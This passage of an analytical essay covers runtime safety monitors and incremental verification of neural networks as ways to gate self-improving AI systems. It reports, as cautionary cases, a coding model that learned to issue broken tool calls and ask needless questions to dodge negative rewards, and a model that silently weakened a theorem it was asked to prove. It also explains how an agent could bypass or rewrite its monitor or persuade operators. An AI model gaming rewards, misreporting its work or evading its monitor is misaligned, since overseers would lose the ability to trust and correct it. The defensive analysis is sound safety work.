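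The system therefore always has an approved plan stored, provided engineers supply a safe one at the start. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers produce. They also prove that the advanced component keeps full control if it proposes only recoverable commands and both the planner and the monitor are as good as possible.

One experiment used the early ACAS Xu networks, which were designed for encounters between two aircraft, as the unverified planner. When three simulated F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle, the networks alone let two of them pass 175 feet apart. With a monitor that required 1,500 feet of separation, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the monitored system kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart. The monitor checks the flight paths, not the networks'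 individual outputs, and it made the system safe without any repair to the networks.

The drawback of a runtime safety layer is the computation it requires during operation. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft on a laptop. Simulating the next minute of flight for fifteen aircraft, one after another, would therefore take about 16 seconds, but the controller chooses a new command every two seconds. With one processor per aircraft, the same check would take about 1.1 seconds. Simpler systems take less time to check. For seven robots moving in two dimensions, the monitor needed about two milliseconds to bound all the positions they might reach under small disturbances.

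### Learning from interventions

In the original Simplex design, as Phan and colleagues describe it, the backup stays in control after a switch, so a neural network that could learn from its mistake would go unused. Their Neural Simplex design retrains the network while the backup is in control. The network continues to propose actions, but the system does not carry them out. A simulator computes what each action would have done, and the training algorithm gives a large penalty for any that would have been unrecoverable. The monitor returns control to the network once the system is far enough from danger.

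Phan and colleagues ran the rover's network, which had already trained for five million steps, on 10,000 journeys. The backup had to intervene in 456 of them, and these interventions allowed about 71,000 training updates. The researchers tested the network without its safety layer from 1,000 starting points, before and after this retraining. The number of journeys on which it reached the target rose from 865 to 970, and the number on which it proposed an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to eight. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less, presumably because few of them involved situations that the network handled badly.

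After 20,000 updates, the network made fewer unsafe proposals, but it ran out of time more often and its average score was slightly worse than at the start. The safety layer had sped up the improvement, but even the final version would have needed the backup on eight journeys in a thousand.

A controller trained with a safety layer may be unsafe if the layer is later removed, depending on how it was trained. In another experiment, Phan and colleagues trained controllers for an inverted pendulum in two ways. In one, the backup replaced every unrecoverable action, and the controller learned from the replacement. In the other, the controller was penalised for proposing such an action. When the researchers tested the controllers without the backup, those trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average. The penalised controllers completed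 all 1,000 runs of 500 steps without proposing one.

A controller can look safe because a monitor corrects it, even if it has learned nothing about safety. An accident-free record under runtime assurance is therefore no evidence that the controller would be safe without the monitor. To get that evidence, operators would have to examine the controller's proposed actions before the monitor corrects them.

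### A system in service

Fighter pilots already depend on a runtime safety layer. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on F-16s in 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor radioed him to recover. Auto GCAS predicted a collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

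In Auto GCAS, the advanced component is the pilot, whom nobody can verify and whose condition can change within seconds. The system works without a model of the pilot. It simulates the recovery manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state and takes over when the predicted path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain.

Hobbs and colleagues give the system's reliability as 98%. If this means that it fails in one emergency out of fifty, it is a great benefit to pilots who rarely need it. At that rate, the same layer would fail about 20 times if a self-improving controller relied on it 1,000 times. The mathematical guarantee allows any number of interventions, but the sensors and machinery that carry them out can fail each time. This may be why Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the advanced component.

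The system is spreading to other aircraft. According to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, the US Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers. After a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan pressed the US Air Force to speed up installation on that model. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (2026) reported in *F-16 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in Testing* that the United States released new flight-control software in July for the two sides to test. A runtime layer can carry over unchanged from one pilot to the next, but a different aircraft may need its own model, recovery manoeuvre and tests.

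### What the guarantee assumes

The proof above holds only if $F$ describes the real world, the monitor knows the state $s$ in time, the system starts in a region $R$ that is large enough to be useful, and the advanced component can't tamper with the switching rule. Vehicles meet these conditions much more easily than software agents.

For a vehicle, $F$ comes from physics, and engineers can measure its errors. If the rover's brakes slowed it at only 1.0 metre per second squared on a slippery floor, it would need 0.32 metres to stop from top speed. In the earlier example, it would stop 0.10 metres from the obstacle instead of 0.22. At 0.7 metres per second squared, it would hit the obstacle. Designers can allow for a known range of braking power by moving the limit further out.

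Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, worked out what evidence the US military's airworthiness criteria would require for a neural network behind a safety filter. That evidence includes reviews of the vehicle model, the limits on disturbances such as wind, and the delays in the control system. They also found that the filter can only partly satisfy the criterion that calls for developers to eliminate software hazards, because it covers only the hazards that someone has expressed as constraints.

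No equation predicts what happens when a coding agent installs a package or changes a server's settings. The monitor can model narrow effects, such as which files a command deletes. It could also block code that skips certificate checks, the fault that the poisoned hyperagent passed on, but only if someone had anticipated it. A software agent's monitor is therefore more like a list of actions its designers thought to forbid than a prediction of where the system will end up.

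Timing is critical for a vehicle. If the rover's sensor readings arrived 0.3 seconds late, the rover would be 0.24 metres closer to the obstacle than they indicated. At a reading of 0.42 metres, the backup would start braking with 0.18 metres left, but the rover would need 0.20 metres to stop. Slagel and colleagues include the interval between checks in their proofs for this reason. In one of their examples, a drone follows another and brakes if it gets too close. When they tried to prove this safe, they found that the interval needed an upper limit.

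Software agents are easier to check at runtime than aircraft, because a computer can hold a command until the check finishes, while an aircraft can't pause in the air. But the harm may not be visible at the time of the check. Insecure code runs normally until someone attacks it, perhaps months later, and by then the agent may have written much more code.

The backup also needs a safe state to aim for. A rover can stop, and an aircraft with enough fuel can circle until someone intervenes. Phan and colleagues' second case study, an artificial pancreas that gives insulin to people with diabetes, is harder because an excessive dose can't be removed. The backup can do no more than switch off the pump, so the monitor allows a dose only if the patient's blood sugar would stay high enough with the pump off from then on. The researchers deliberately undertrained the first controller, which proposed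 an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs before it was retrained and in none afterward.

Operators can undo some of a software agent's actions by stopping it and restoring the changed files from a backup. They can't recall an email, a payment or a published password, so the monitor has to judge these actions before the agent takes them, as it has to judge an insulin dose before it is given. Stopping an agent can also do damage, for example when it is halfway through moving a company's records to a new database.

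### A monitor that the improving system cannot alter

Sha and colleagues designed the monitor to be independent from the start. The new software can reach the rest of the system only through a trusted safety unit. They allow that unit to run at a higher priority, so that a program stuck in a loop can't use up the processor time the unit needs. Software modules also normally have their own areas of memory. The three-computer demonstration withstood malicious attempts by someone with full administrator rights on one computer, but that guarantee ends if the attacker reaches a second. Mehmood and colleagues suggest putting the unverified controllers on dedicated hardware.

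This separation is natural in a vehicle. The advanced component sends a few numbers for steering and acceleration, and no value it sends can rewrite the monitor, as long as the monitor handles its inputs correctly.

A self-improving software agent is different because its job is to edit files and run programs. The hyperagents described earlier can rewrite their whole program. If the monitor were part of that program, they could rewrite it too, and the proof would no longer apply. The monitor therefore has to stay outside the agent's control, as the evaluation did in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments. It should run on a separate machine, under credentials the agent never holds, and every action with outside effects should have to pass through it. If the agent finds another route, such as a forgotten network connection or an operator it can persuade, the switching rule never takes effect.

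Tegmark and Omohundro's warning that a capable AI will find any gap applies most strongly here. An ordinary bug exposes a weakness in the monitor only by chance, but a system that improves by trial and error may find the weakness because exploiting it is rewarded. Suppose an obstacle on the rover's shortest route sticks out further between two sensors than the designers allowed for. Training for speed would favour versions that drive close to it, because the monitor would neither stop nor penalise them until one crashed. The proof covers every possible set of weights, but only under its assumptions, and training can steer the system towards situations where those assumptions fail.

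Defenders of runtime assurance can reply that re-certification also needs a protected component, because the system must not alter the verifier. A monitor at least stays the same from one version to the next, so engineers can spend years verifying and attacking it, and each weakness they fix stays fixed for all later versions.

### The price of caution

Hobbs and colleagues, who advocate runtime assurance, acknowledge that it adds cost, complexity, parts that can fail and points of attack. They advise against it when a simple controller would do, or when engineers can exhaustively verify the advanced component. If re-certification could verify every version that thoroughly, they would therefore leave the monitor out.

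A safe system may also fail to do its job. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues measured this in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* by placing simulated robots around a circle and having each cross to the opposite side. In the basic design, a risk to any two robots switched all of them to the stored plan, which tended to drive them out of the circle. The monitor then returned control, the robots headed inwards, and the same thing happened again.

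Sheikhi and colleagues' remedy is to switch one robot at a time to its stored plan and to check the combined plan again after each change, until it is safe. They ran each design 20 times for every number of robots and recorded the share of robots that arrived:

| Robots | All switch together | Only some switch |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 99% |
| 13 | 0% | 94% |
| 14 | 0% | 88% |
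| 15 | 0% | 80% |
| 16 | 0% | 59% |

Most of the loss came from crude switching. The remedy requires more checks at each step and can't fully compensate for crowding.

Other designs avoid abrupt switching. The Robotarium's filter computes the safe command closest to the one the advanced component requested. In the first step of the earlier example, such a filter would brake the rover at about 1.4 metres per second squared instead of the full 1.6. The intervention is smoother and causes less wear, but the filter needs more computation and a mathematical description of the safe region.

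False alarms also make people more likely to switch a safety system off if they can. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to disable Auto GCAS. Its designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. To find out when pilots would welcome an intervention, they had them dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded that pilots would not consider an intervention a nuisance if less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash. Although it makes sense to give a pilot an off switch, a self-improving system must not have access to one.

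The black-box design partly addresses the complaint that a fixed monitor wastes the improvements of later versions. Its backup planner needs no verification, so it can improve along with the advanced component. A better planner finds safe ways out of more situations, so the monitor can approve more of the advanced component's proposals. In a test with four aircraft, the ACAS Xu networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. With the same networks as the backup planner, the monitored system let the aircraft pass 1,600 feet apart, still above the required 1,500, and fly much straighter routes.

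However, the monitor's model of the world does not improve by itself, and engineers must reverify the monitor whenever they extend that model.

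## How far an old proof can be reused for a new version

A proof about a network has to be redone for every version, unlike the proof behind a monitor. But if the new version resembles the old one, the verifier can use the old proof's record of which calculations succeeded and which didn't help.

### Dividing a network into cases

Most complete verifiers for neural networks use a method called branch and bound. The verifier calculates a range that is certain to contain every output. If the whole range meets the specification, the proof is finished. If not, the range may be too wide, so the verifier divides the problem into two smaller ones and tries again.

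A network with one input and two hidden nodes is enough to show this. The example follows one by Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*:

$$f(x)=\max(0,-2x)+\max(0,x).$$

Suppose the output must not exceed 12 for any input between −5 and 3. Taken separately, the first node is at most 10 and the second at most 3, so the output is at most 13, which is too loose a bound to prove the specification. No input produces 13, because the first node is positive only for negative inputs and the second only for positive ones.

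The verifier therefore splits the first node into two cases. If the node is on, the input lies between −5 and 0 and the output is $-2x$, which is at most 10. If the node is off, the input lies between 0 and 3 and the output is $x$, which is at most 3. Both cases meet the specification, so the proof is complete after three calculations.

The verifier stores the splits as a tree. The root is the whole problem, each split adds two branches, and the leaves are the cases the verifier settled. If a network has few inputs, the verifier can also split the range of an input instead of a node. For ACAS Xu, it might examine near and distant intruders separately.

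A verifier that split all 300 hidden nodes of an ACAS Xu network would face $2^{300}$ cases, a number with 91 digits, so the choice of splits matters a great deal. Verifiers use a rule of thumb to guess which split will tighten the bounds most, and a poor guess can double the remaining work without bringing a proof closer.

Now suppose an update changes the weight −2 to −2.1. A verifier that starts from scratch gets a bound of 13.5, which doesn't prove the property, so it splits the first node and gets bounds of 10.5 and 3. A verifier with the old tree skips the first calculation and goes straight to the two leaves. If the update changes the weight to −2.5 instead, the first leaf gives a bound of 12.5, and the input −5 produces exactly that output. The verifier still finds this fault when it uses the old tree, because it reuses only the division into cases and recalculates the bound for each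 case.

### Reusing, reordering and pruning the tree

In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a tool called IVAN and proved it sound and complete, provided the underlying bounds are sound. The leaves of any such tree together cover every input in the specification, whichever network the tree came from. If a leaf no longer yields a proof, IVAN splits it further.

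The paper's small example is a network with two inputs, four hidden nodes and one output, which must never fall below −14. The verifier's first lower bound on the output is 7 below this limit, so it has to split the problem into cases. It finishes with a tree of nine cases, of which four were split further and five are leaves. An updated network with slightly different weights needs a tree of the same shape. Verifying it from scratch takes nine bounding steps, but starting from the five old leaves takes five.

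If the new version needs the same tree of cases as the old one, reusing the old proof's splits saves just under half of the bounding steps. A tree with $n$ leaves has $2n-1$ cases, and reuse skips only the $n-1$ that were split, so a larger saving requires a smaller tree.

IVAN gets one by judging the old splits with hindsight. Let $b(c)$ be the lower bound that the verifier found for case $c$, and let $c^+$ and $c^-$ be the two cases that result from splitting node $r$. The improvement from the split is

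$$I(c,r)=\min\{b(c^+),b(c^-)\}-b(c).$$

A split is therefore only as good as the worse of its two results. IVAN averages the improvement over all the places where the old proof split node $r$ and calls the average $H_{\text{obs}}(r)$. It then combines this with the score $H(c,r)$ from the usual rule of thumb:

$$H_{\Delta}(c,r)=\alpha H(c,r)+(1-\alpha)\,\bigl(H_{\text{obs}}(r)-\theta\bigr).$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the rule of thumb keeps. The threshold $\theta$ separates the splits that helped from those that did not. In the small example, a verifier that starts from scratch with the new order needs five bounding steps and two splits.

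The full method also prunes the old tree. In the example, the first split had achieved little, so IVAN removes it along with one of its two branches, and the other branch takes its place. The pruned tree has three leaves, all of which yield a proof for the updated network, so the full method needs three bounding steps instead of nine.

Much of this gain comes from having worked on the problem before, since verifying the old network a second time would also be faster with the useless splits removed.

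### What IVAN achieved

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN mainly on networks whose weights they had rounded to 16 or 8 bits, a common way to make a network smaller and faster. For image classifiers, the property to verify was that slight changes to an image don't change its classification. As of 2023, IVAN's geometric mean speedup over verifying the rounded network from scratch was 2.4x on the image classifiers and 3.8x on the ACAS Xu networks.

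Hard problems benefited most. In the best case, verification time fell from 75.54 seconds to 1.73, as pruning shrank the tree from 345 cases to 28. On the same network, 83 easy problems gained little or nothing, but IVAN needed only about 16 seconds for all of them together. This pattern suits a gate, because a version can't pass until the slowest proof finishes.

The gains shrank as the changes grew. Ugare and colleagues also ran a stress test in which they randomly changed every weight by 2%, 5% or 10%. The table gives the speedups for five image networks. The rounding columns compare total times, and the other columns give averages over 100 properties. A value below 1 means IVAN was slower than starting from scratch.

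| Network | 16-bit rounding | 8-bit rounding | Random 2% | Random 5% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photos, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photos, wide | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photos, deep | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

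At 10%, four of the five networks took longer to verify with the old tree than without it. The old splits no longer suited the new weights, but the verifier still had to work through all the cases they created.

Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2% test is harsher than practical updates such as rounding or fine-tuning, which tend to affect some layers more than others. They may be right, but none of the updates they tested came from further training. Rounding is meant to preserve a network's behaviour, while a self-improving system updates itself in order to behave differently. The experiments are therefore better evidence about compressing a finished network than about improving one.

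### How far the weights may move

For changes to the last layer alone, Ugare and colleagues proved how large an update can be before the old tree might fail. Let $h$ be the list of values that enter the last layer and $A$ the matrix of its weights. Leaving out the constant terms, the output is $Ah$, and the specification requires $c^{\top}Ah\ge 0$ for some fixed list of numbers $c$. An update adds a matrix $E$ to the weights, which changes the left-hand side by $c^{\top}Eh$. The size of this change is at most

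$$|c^{\top}Eh|\le \lVert c\rVert\,\lVert E\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose the old proof found a lowest value of $B>0$ over all its leaves, and that $\lVert h\rVert$ never exceeds $\eta$. The old tree then still proves the specification if

$$\lVert E\rVert\le\frac{B}{\lVert c\rVert\,\eta}.$$

For example, suppose the score of one advisory must stay above that of another. Then $c$ has the entries 1 and −1, and its length is about 1.41. If the margin $B$ is 2 and $\eta$ is 10, the update's size can be at most 0.14. The last layer of an ACAS Xu network has 250 weights, so an update spread equally across them could change each by about 0.009.

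Like the radius of Scrivens's ball, the limit is a safety margin divided by a measure of sensitivity. It doesn't extend to earlier layers, where the effect of a change depends on all the layers that follow. Ugare and colleagues left that case to future work.

Wei and Liu handle changes in every layer by replacing each weight with an interval and calculating the bounds once for the whole interval. In the two-node example, letting the weight −2 vary between −2.1 and −1.9 raises the bound for the first leaf from 10 to 10.5. That is still below 12, so the calculation covers every version in the interval, and a new version only needs a check that its weights lie inside. But if the interval extended to −2.5, the proof would fail for the whole interval, even though most versions in it meet the specification.

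Ugare and colleagues compared each original network with single modified copies. Wei and Liu followed one network through 100 successive training steps, which is closer to self-improvement. The network had four layers, with 100 nodes in each hidden layer, and predicted how a person would move. Verifying it from scratch took an average of 11.55 seconds per step. Reusing the old division into cases cut this to 3.90 seconds, and adding interval weights cut it to 0.43. When training changed only the last layer, the verifier could also store its results for the earlier layers, and the time fell from 11.40 seconds to 0.12.

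These updates were tiny, with no weight changing by more than about 0.0005 in one step. Wei and Liu made the intervals five times as wide as the largest change. Once a weight leaves its interval, the verifier has to build a new interval network around the current weights. Such intervals are a form of certified region, and whether a verifier can build them fast enough depends on the rate of updates.

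The verifier could prove the specification for only about 93% of the input region, with or without the shortcuts. A sound gate would therefore have had to reject each of these versions or forbid its use in the unproved part of the region.

### Storing bounds or contradictions

Verifiers can also reuse bounds from the middle of a network. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) does this with a tool called FANC, which uses templates. A template gives a range for each node in a middle layer, and the verifier has already proved that the remaining layers turn any values in those ranges into an acceptable output. For a new question, the verifier calculates ranges only up to that layer. If they fit inside the template, it can skip the remaining layers.

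A template depends on the weights of the layers after it, so an update to those layers invalidates it. FANC therefore transforms the old templates to suit the new version. On rounded networks and pruned ones, from which developers have removed less important weights, it was up to 4.1 times as fast as the verifier it built on. But FANC is incomplete, so it may fail to prove a property that holds. It also handles fewer kinds of property than IVAN, though it does cover properties concerning images in which an attacker has altered a small patch.

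Incremental solving stores the reasons a violation is impossible. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepInc, a tool of this kind that builds on the method Katz and colleagues used for ACAS Xu. The solver assumes that a violation exists and looks for a contradiction in each case. In the two-node example, an output above 12 with the first node on would require an input below −6, but the inputs stop at −5. If the weight changes to −2.1, the input would have to be below about −5.7, so the contradiction remains. At −2.5, the input would only have to be below −4.8, so the contradiction disappears and the solver finds a counterexample.

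Yang and colleagues tested DeepInc on five of the ACAS Xu networks, changing all or some of the weights at random by up to 5%. DeepInc was faster than its ordinary counterpart in 81% of cases and needed about half the total time. Between 86% and 89% of the old contradictions still led directly to a proof, with no clear decline as the changes grew from 0.1% to 5%. This looks steadier than IVAN, which was slower than starting from scratch on one network when the weights changed by 5%. But the two tests used different networks and measurements, and the same percentage change can alter one network's behaviour much more than another's.

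Reuse helped most when a property failed. DeepInc's speed advantage was 61% on properties that held and 4,101% on properties that did not, because a new counterexample often lay in the same part of the tree as the old one. A gate for a self-improving system can therefore quickly reject a candidate that still has its predecessor's fault.

Every modified network in the experiment received the same verdict as its original, so the experiment did not test how quickly DeepInc would catch an update that breaks a property for the first time, which is the main thing a gate has to do. Whenever DeepInc was slower than a fresh start on a property that failed, the counterexample lay outside the part of the tree it had searched first.

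Later work on changed networks has also made more progress on rejecting versions than on accepting them. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the old tree to search first where a counterexample seems most likely. In tests on 1,445 problems from 15 networks, its tool, Olive, was clearly faster than earlier methods where a counterexample existed, but only matched IVAN where the property held. To accept a good version, the verifier must settle every case, so a better search order helps less.

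### When templates fail

An August 2026 study examined why templates work well for some networks and not for others. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, begin with a formula for the speedup. Suppose a verifier has to answer $r$ questions about a network with $L$ layers, and that it stores $m$ templates at layer $k$. If a fraction $\rho$ of the questions fit inside a template, the speedup is

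$$S=\left(1+\lambda\frac{m}{r}+\frac{\eta m}{L\nu}-\rho\,\frac{L-k}{L}\right)^{-1}.$$

The term with $\lambda$ is the work of building the templates, spread over all the questions. The next term is the work of comparing a question with the templates, where $\eta$ is the time per template (unrelated to the $\eta$ above) and $\nu$ is the time to process one layer. The last term is the work saved by skipping the later layers.

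In a seven-layer network with a template after the second layer, the speedup is about 2.1 if 80% of the questions fit and using templates adds 5% of the ordinary verification time. If no question fits, the verifier is about 5% slower than without templates. Even if every question fit and using templates took no extra time, the speedup could not exceed 3.5, because the verifier still has to process the first two layers each time.

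Das and colleagues explain the differences in $\rho$ by what they call jointly stable neurons, or nodes. A node is stable for a question if the verifier can determine that it is always on or always off. The verifier has to approximate unstable nodes, and the approximation errors accumulate through the layers. They measure the share of nodes in a layer that are stable for at least a given fraction of the questions.

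The measure matters because a template has to include every unstable node of every question it covers. Suppose 100 questions each have ten unstable nodes in a layer of 200. One template can cover all the questions and remain precise if the same ten nodes are unstable every time. If the unstable nodes differ between questions, the template may have to treat most of the layer as unstable, which makes its bounds too loose to prove anything.

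In the experiments, the benefit of templates depended heavily on how developers had trained the network. On one digit-recognition network trained to resist altered patches, about 99% of the questions fitted a template, and verification was up to 2.1 times as fast as without templates. On a photo-recognition network with ordinary training, none fitted. The researchers' FastCert tool first tries 200 sample questions, then chooses the best layers for templates or uses none. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier way of reusing templates. Where templates did not help, it reduced the average slowdown from 10.1% to 1.6%.

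This study mainly concerns many questions about one network, up to 75,000 about a single image, so it bears only indirectly on successive versions. If a gate had to rebuild its templates for each version, $r$ would count only the questions about that version, and with a short list of properties, the templates might never save as much work as they take to build. The study doesn't measure whether nodes stable in one version remain stable in the next. It suggests that developers could reduce the work of re-certification by training networks to have stable nodes, though this training also restricts what a network can learn.

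### Why software is easier

Verifiers for ordinary software already reuse earlier results on an industrial scale, as both Ugare and colleagues and Das and colleagues point out. A programmer usually edits a small part of a large program. Suppose engineers have proved what each function in a program does, and someone rewrites the function that sorts a list. The engineers have to repair the proof that this function returns a sorted list, but the proofs about the functions that call it still hold because they rely only on the list being sorted.

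A neural network has no such internal boundaries. Training usually changes weights in many layers at once, and nobody has specified what each node is supposed to do, so there is no smaller proof to repair. Networks are easier in one respect, because new weights don't change the order of the calculations, while an edit to a program can change which instructions run.

Self-improving agents that rewrite their own code but not the model's weights could therefore benefit from the methods for reusing software proofs. If engineers had proved that an agent's download function always checks security certificates, an edit to its logging function would not invalidate the proof. But such proofs cover only the program, so they would not have detected the poisoned hyperagent's flaw, which was a standing instruction to a language model.

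### After a large change

Methods for reusing a proof on a changed network mostly assume that the old and new versions have the same architecture and similar weights. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) includes this assumption in its definition of incremental verification. Larger changes leave less of the old proof to reuse, and what can still be reused depends on the kind of change.

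Retraining from a random start keeps the architecture, so the old tree can still serve as a list of cases, but its splits may be useless because the order of the nodes within a layer is arbitrary. A node that detected oncoming aircraft in the old network may do something unrelated in the new one. A verifier would probably do better to start again. Fine-tuning is more promising because it begins from the old weights, but the 10% stress test suggests that this does not guarantee a useful tree.

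A new architecture removes or renumbers the nodes, so splits on nodes lose their meaning, but splits on inputs could still be useful. If the old ACAS Xu proof had to divide the range of distances finely near 1,500 feet, the same division might help with a completely different network, since distance is still one of the inputs. The tests of IVAN did not cover this. Wei and Liu note that keeping the old cases works best when the way of choosing them does not depend on the network, which is a reason to expect some benefit.

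An old proof can fully cover a new specification if the network stays the same. A proof for intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away also covers intruders between 1,600 and 1,700. If the range grows to 2,000 feet, the verifier needs to examine only the added 200 feet. But the specification and the network often change together. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) considers self-driving cars, whose developers keep finding new examples on the road and fine-tuning the network in response, and either the new examples or the fine-tuning can invalidate the earlier proof.

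The verifier in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) records conflicts, which are combinations of node states that can't occur, and skips them when answering later questions. In one experiment, this reduced the average time from 84.1 seconds to 43.9. Elsaleh and colleagues proved the method sound when the later question is narrower and concerns the same network, so their proof doesn't cover a changed network.

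That proof does not carry over to a changed network. In the two-node example, the nodes can never both be on, so the verifier would record that as a conflict. If an update adds 1 to the input of the second node, both are on for every input between −1 and 0. A verifier that reused the old conflict would skip those inputs and could accept a version that fails on them.

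## Whether verification can keep pace with updates

Reusing an old proof shortens the work on each new version, but a self-improving system may also shorten the time available for that work. Suppose a new version arrives every $T$ hours, a verifier needs $V$ hours to reach a verdict on it, and $k$ verifiers work in parallel. Each hour brings $1/T$ versions, and the verifiers clear $k/V$, so a backlog grows whenever

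$$V>kT.$$

For example, if a new version arrives every five hours and two verifiers each take 20 hours to check one, 4.8 versions arrive each day and the verifiers clear 2.4, leaving a backlog of 72 after 30 days. Four verifiers would stop the backlog from growing, but each verdict would still come 20 hours after checking begins, when the system has already produced four newer versions. The verifiers can reduce this delay by dividing the cases of a single branch-and-bound proof among themselves.

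Operators who face a backlog can make the system wait for each verdict. In the example, with both verifiers sharing the work on each proof, this would double the interval between versions to ten hours. Operators can also certify only every second version. Later versions inherit the improvements in the skipped versions, but the certified versions differ more from one another, which makes old proofs less useful. Or operators can run unverified versions and either accept the risk or keep a monitor and a backup.

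How long a faster verifier helps depends on how quickly the interval between updates shrinks. Suppose a verifier is only just keeping pace when the interval starts to halve every three months. A one-off speedup by a factor $s$ would then let it keep pace for another $3\log_2 s$ months. IVAN's 2.4-fold speedup on image classifiers would provide 3.8 months, and a tenfold speedup would provide ten. If the interval halved only every 18 months, the 2.4-fold speedup would be enough for almost two years.

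### How often current systems change

The software company Cursor retrains the model behind its coding agent, Composer, on live use, and produces a new checkpoint (a saved set of weights) every five hours. A proof about the previous day's model would therefore be four or five versions out of date. Daily Dose of Data Science, which dates the method to March 2026, says that users' interactions with one checkpoint supply the reward signals for the next. According to a summary on daily.dev, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. But the model also learned to issue broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

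Agents that rewrite their own code can change even faster because they don't need retraining. The experiments in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) ran 15 rounds of self-improvement, each lasting at most half an hour. A verifier that took eight hours would return its first result after the run had ended. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) removes benchmark tasks from the loop. Its system, ELITE, creates several variants in parallel, checks each at a gate, merges the results into one agent and checks that agent at another gate. If the gates had to wait for proofs, the time needed to produce them would probably limit the speed of the loop.

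Waiting for verification would slow some of these systems considerably. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent for scientific discovery that revised itself a median of 11 times per run. In seven runs, its original configuration never improved on the starting program, so all the progress in those runs came after it modified itself. If each revision had to wait a day for a proof, a typical run would take 11 days longer.

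In *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了*, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) counted 14 flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI between January 1 and September 22, 2026, or one every 19 days. Anthropic's average interval fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second. Part of the drop came from having more product lines, since successive versions of its Opus model were 57 and then 60 days apart. According to the article, the two companies' combined interval fell from 73 days in 2023 to 18 in 2026, halving about every 18 months.

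Businesses that build on these models also have to decide whether each new version is safe for their purposes. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that the models in use have a half-life of six weeks, based on data from the cloud company Vercel.

The interval between models could shrink faster as AI takes over more of the research. 新智元 reports Anthropic's own estimate that Claude could independently lead less than 1% of AI research and development in February 2026, 12% in May, 22% in July and 26% in August. By mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 times as many eight-hour days as human researchers. These figures measure who does the work, not how much sooner the next model arrives.

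Developers can also choose to slow down. In August 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) suggested that frontier releases had almost paused. It pointed to a White House plan to vet the most capable models before wide release, but noted that no formal agreement required a pause. In early September, four companies launched or upgraded models within a week, according to CNBC reporting relayed in *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (IT之家, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the companies were all speeding up, partly because everyone was back from the summer holidays.

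### AI can also write proofs

If AI speeds up updates, it may also speed up the writing of proofs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 proved that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. The model wrote about 7,800 lines of proof in roughly 96 hours, using as a template a closely related 5,300-line proof that had taken human experts several months. An earlier attempt to have the model complete an abandoned proof had stalled.

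The proof checker Rocq confirmed each step, so readers don't have to trust the model's reasoning, but they do have to check which statement it proved. When the model got stuck on one part of the proof, it silently weakened the statement to one it could prove, and the change was noticed only during work on the final theorem. A gate can prevent this by keeping the required statement where the system can't edit it.

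*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real software issues. In one, a plotting library cut off part of some histograms. The formal specification for the repair requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point and touch the outermost point on each side.

The work their method requires depends mainly on the size of the change, so it suits frequent updates. The proof covers only new or modified code, on average two functions and 14 lines. For each unchanged function that this code calls, the proof relies on an axiom, a statement about the function's behaviour that is assumed to be true. Ma and colleagues also prepared specifications and proofs for 242 of 266 larger tasks, which change nine functions and 146 lines on average. They knew the correct repair in every case, but it would not be known when deciding whether to accept a self-improving system's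 update.

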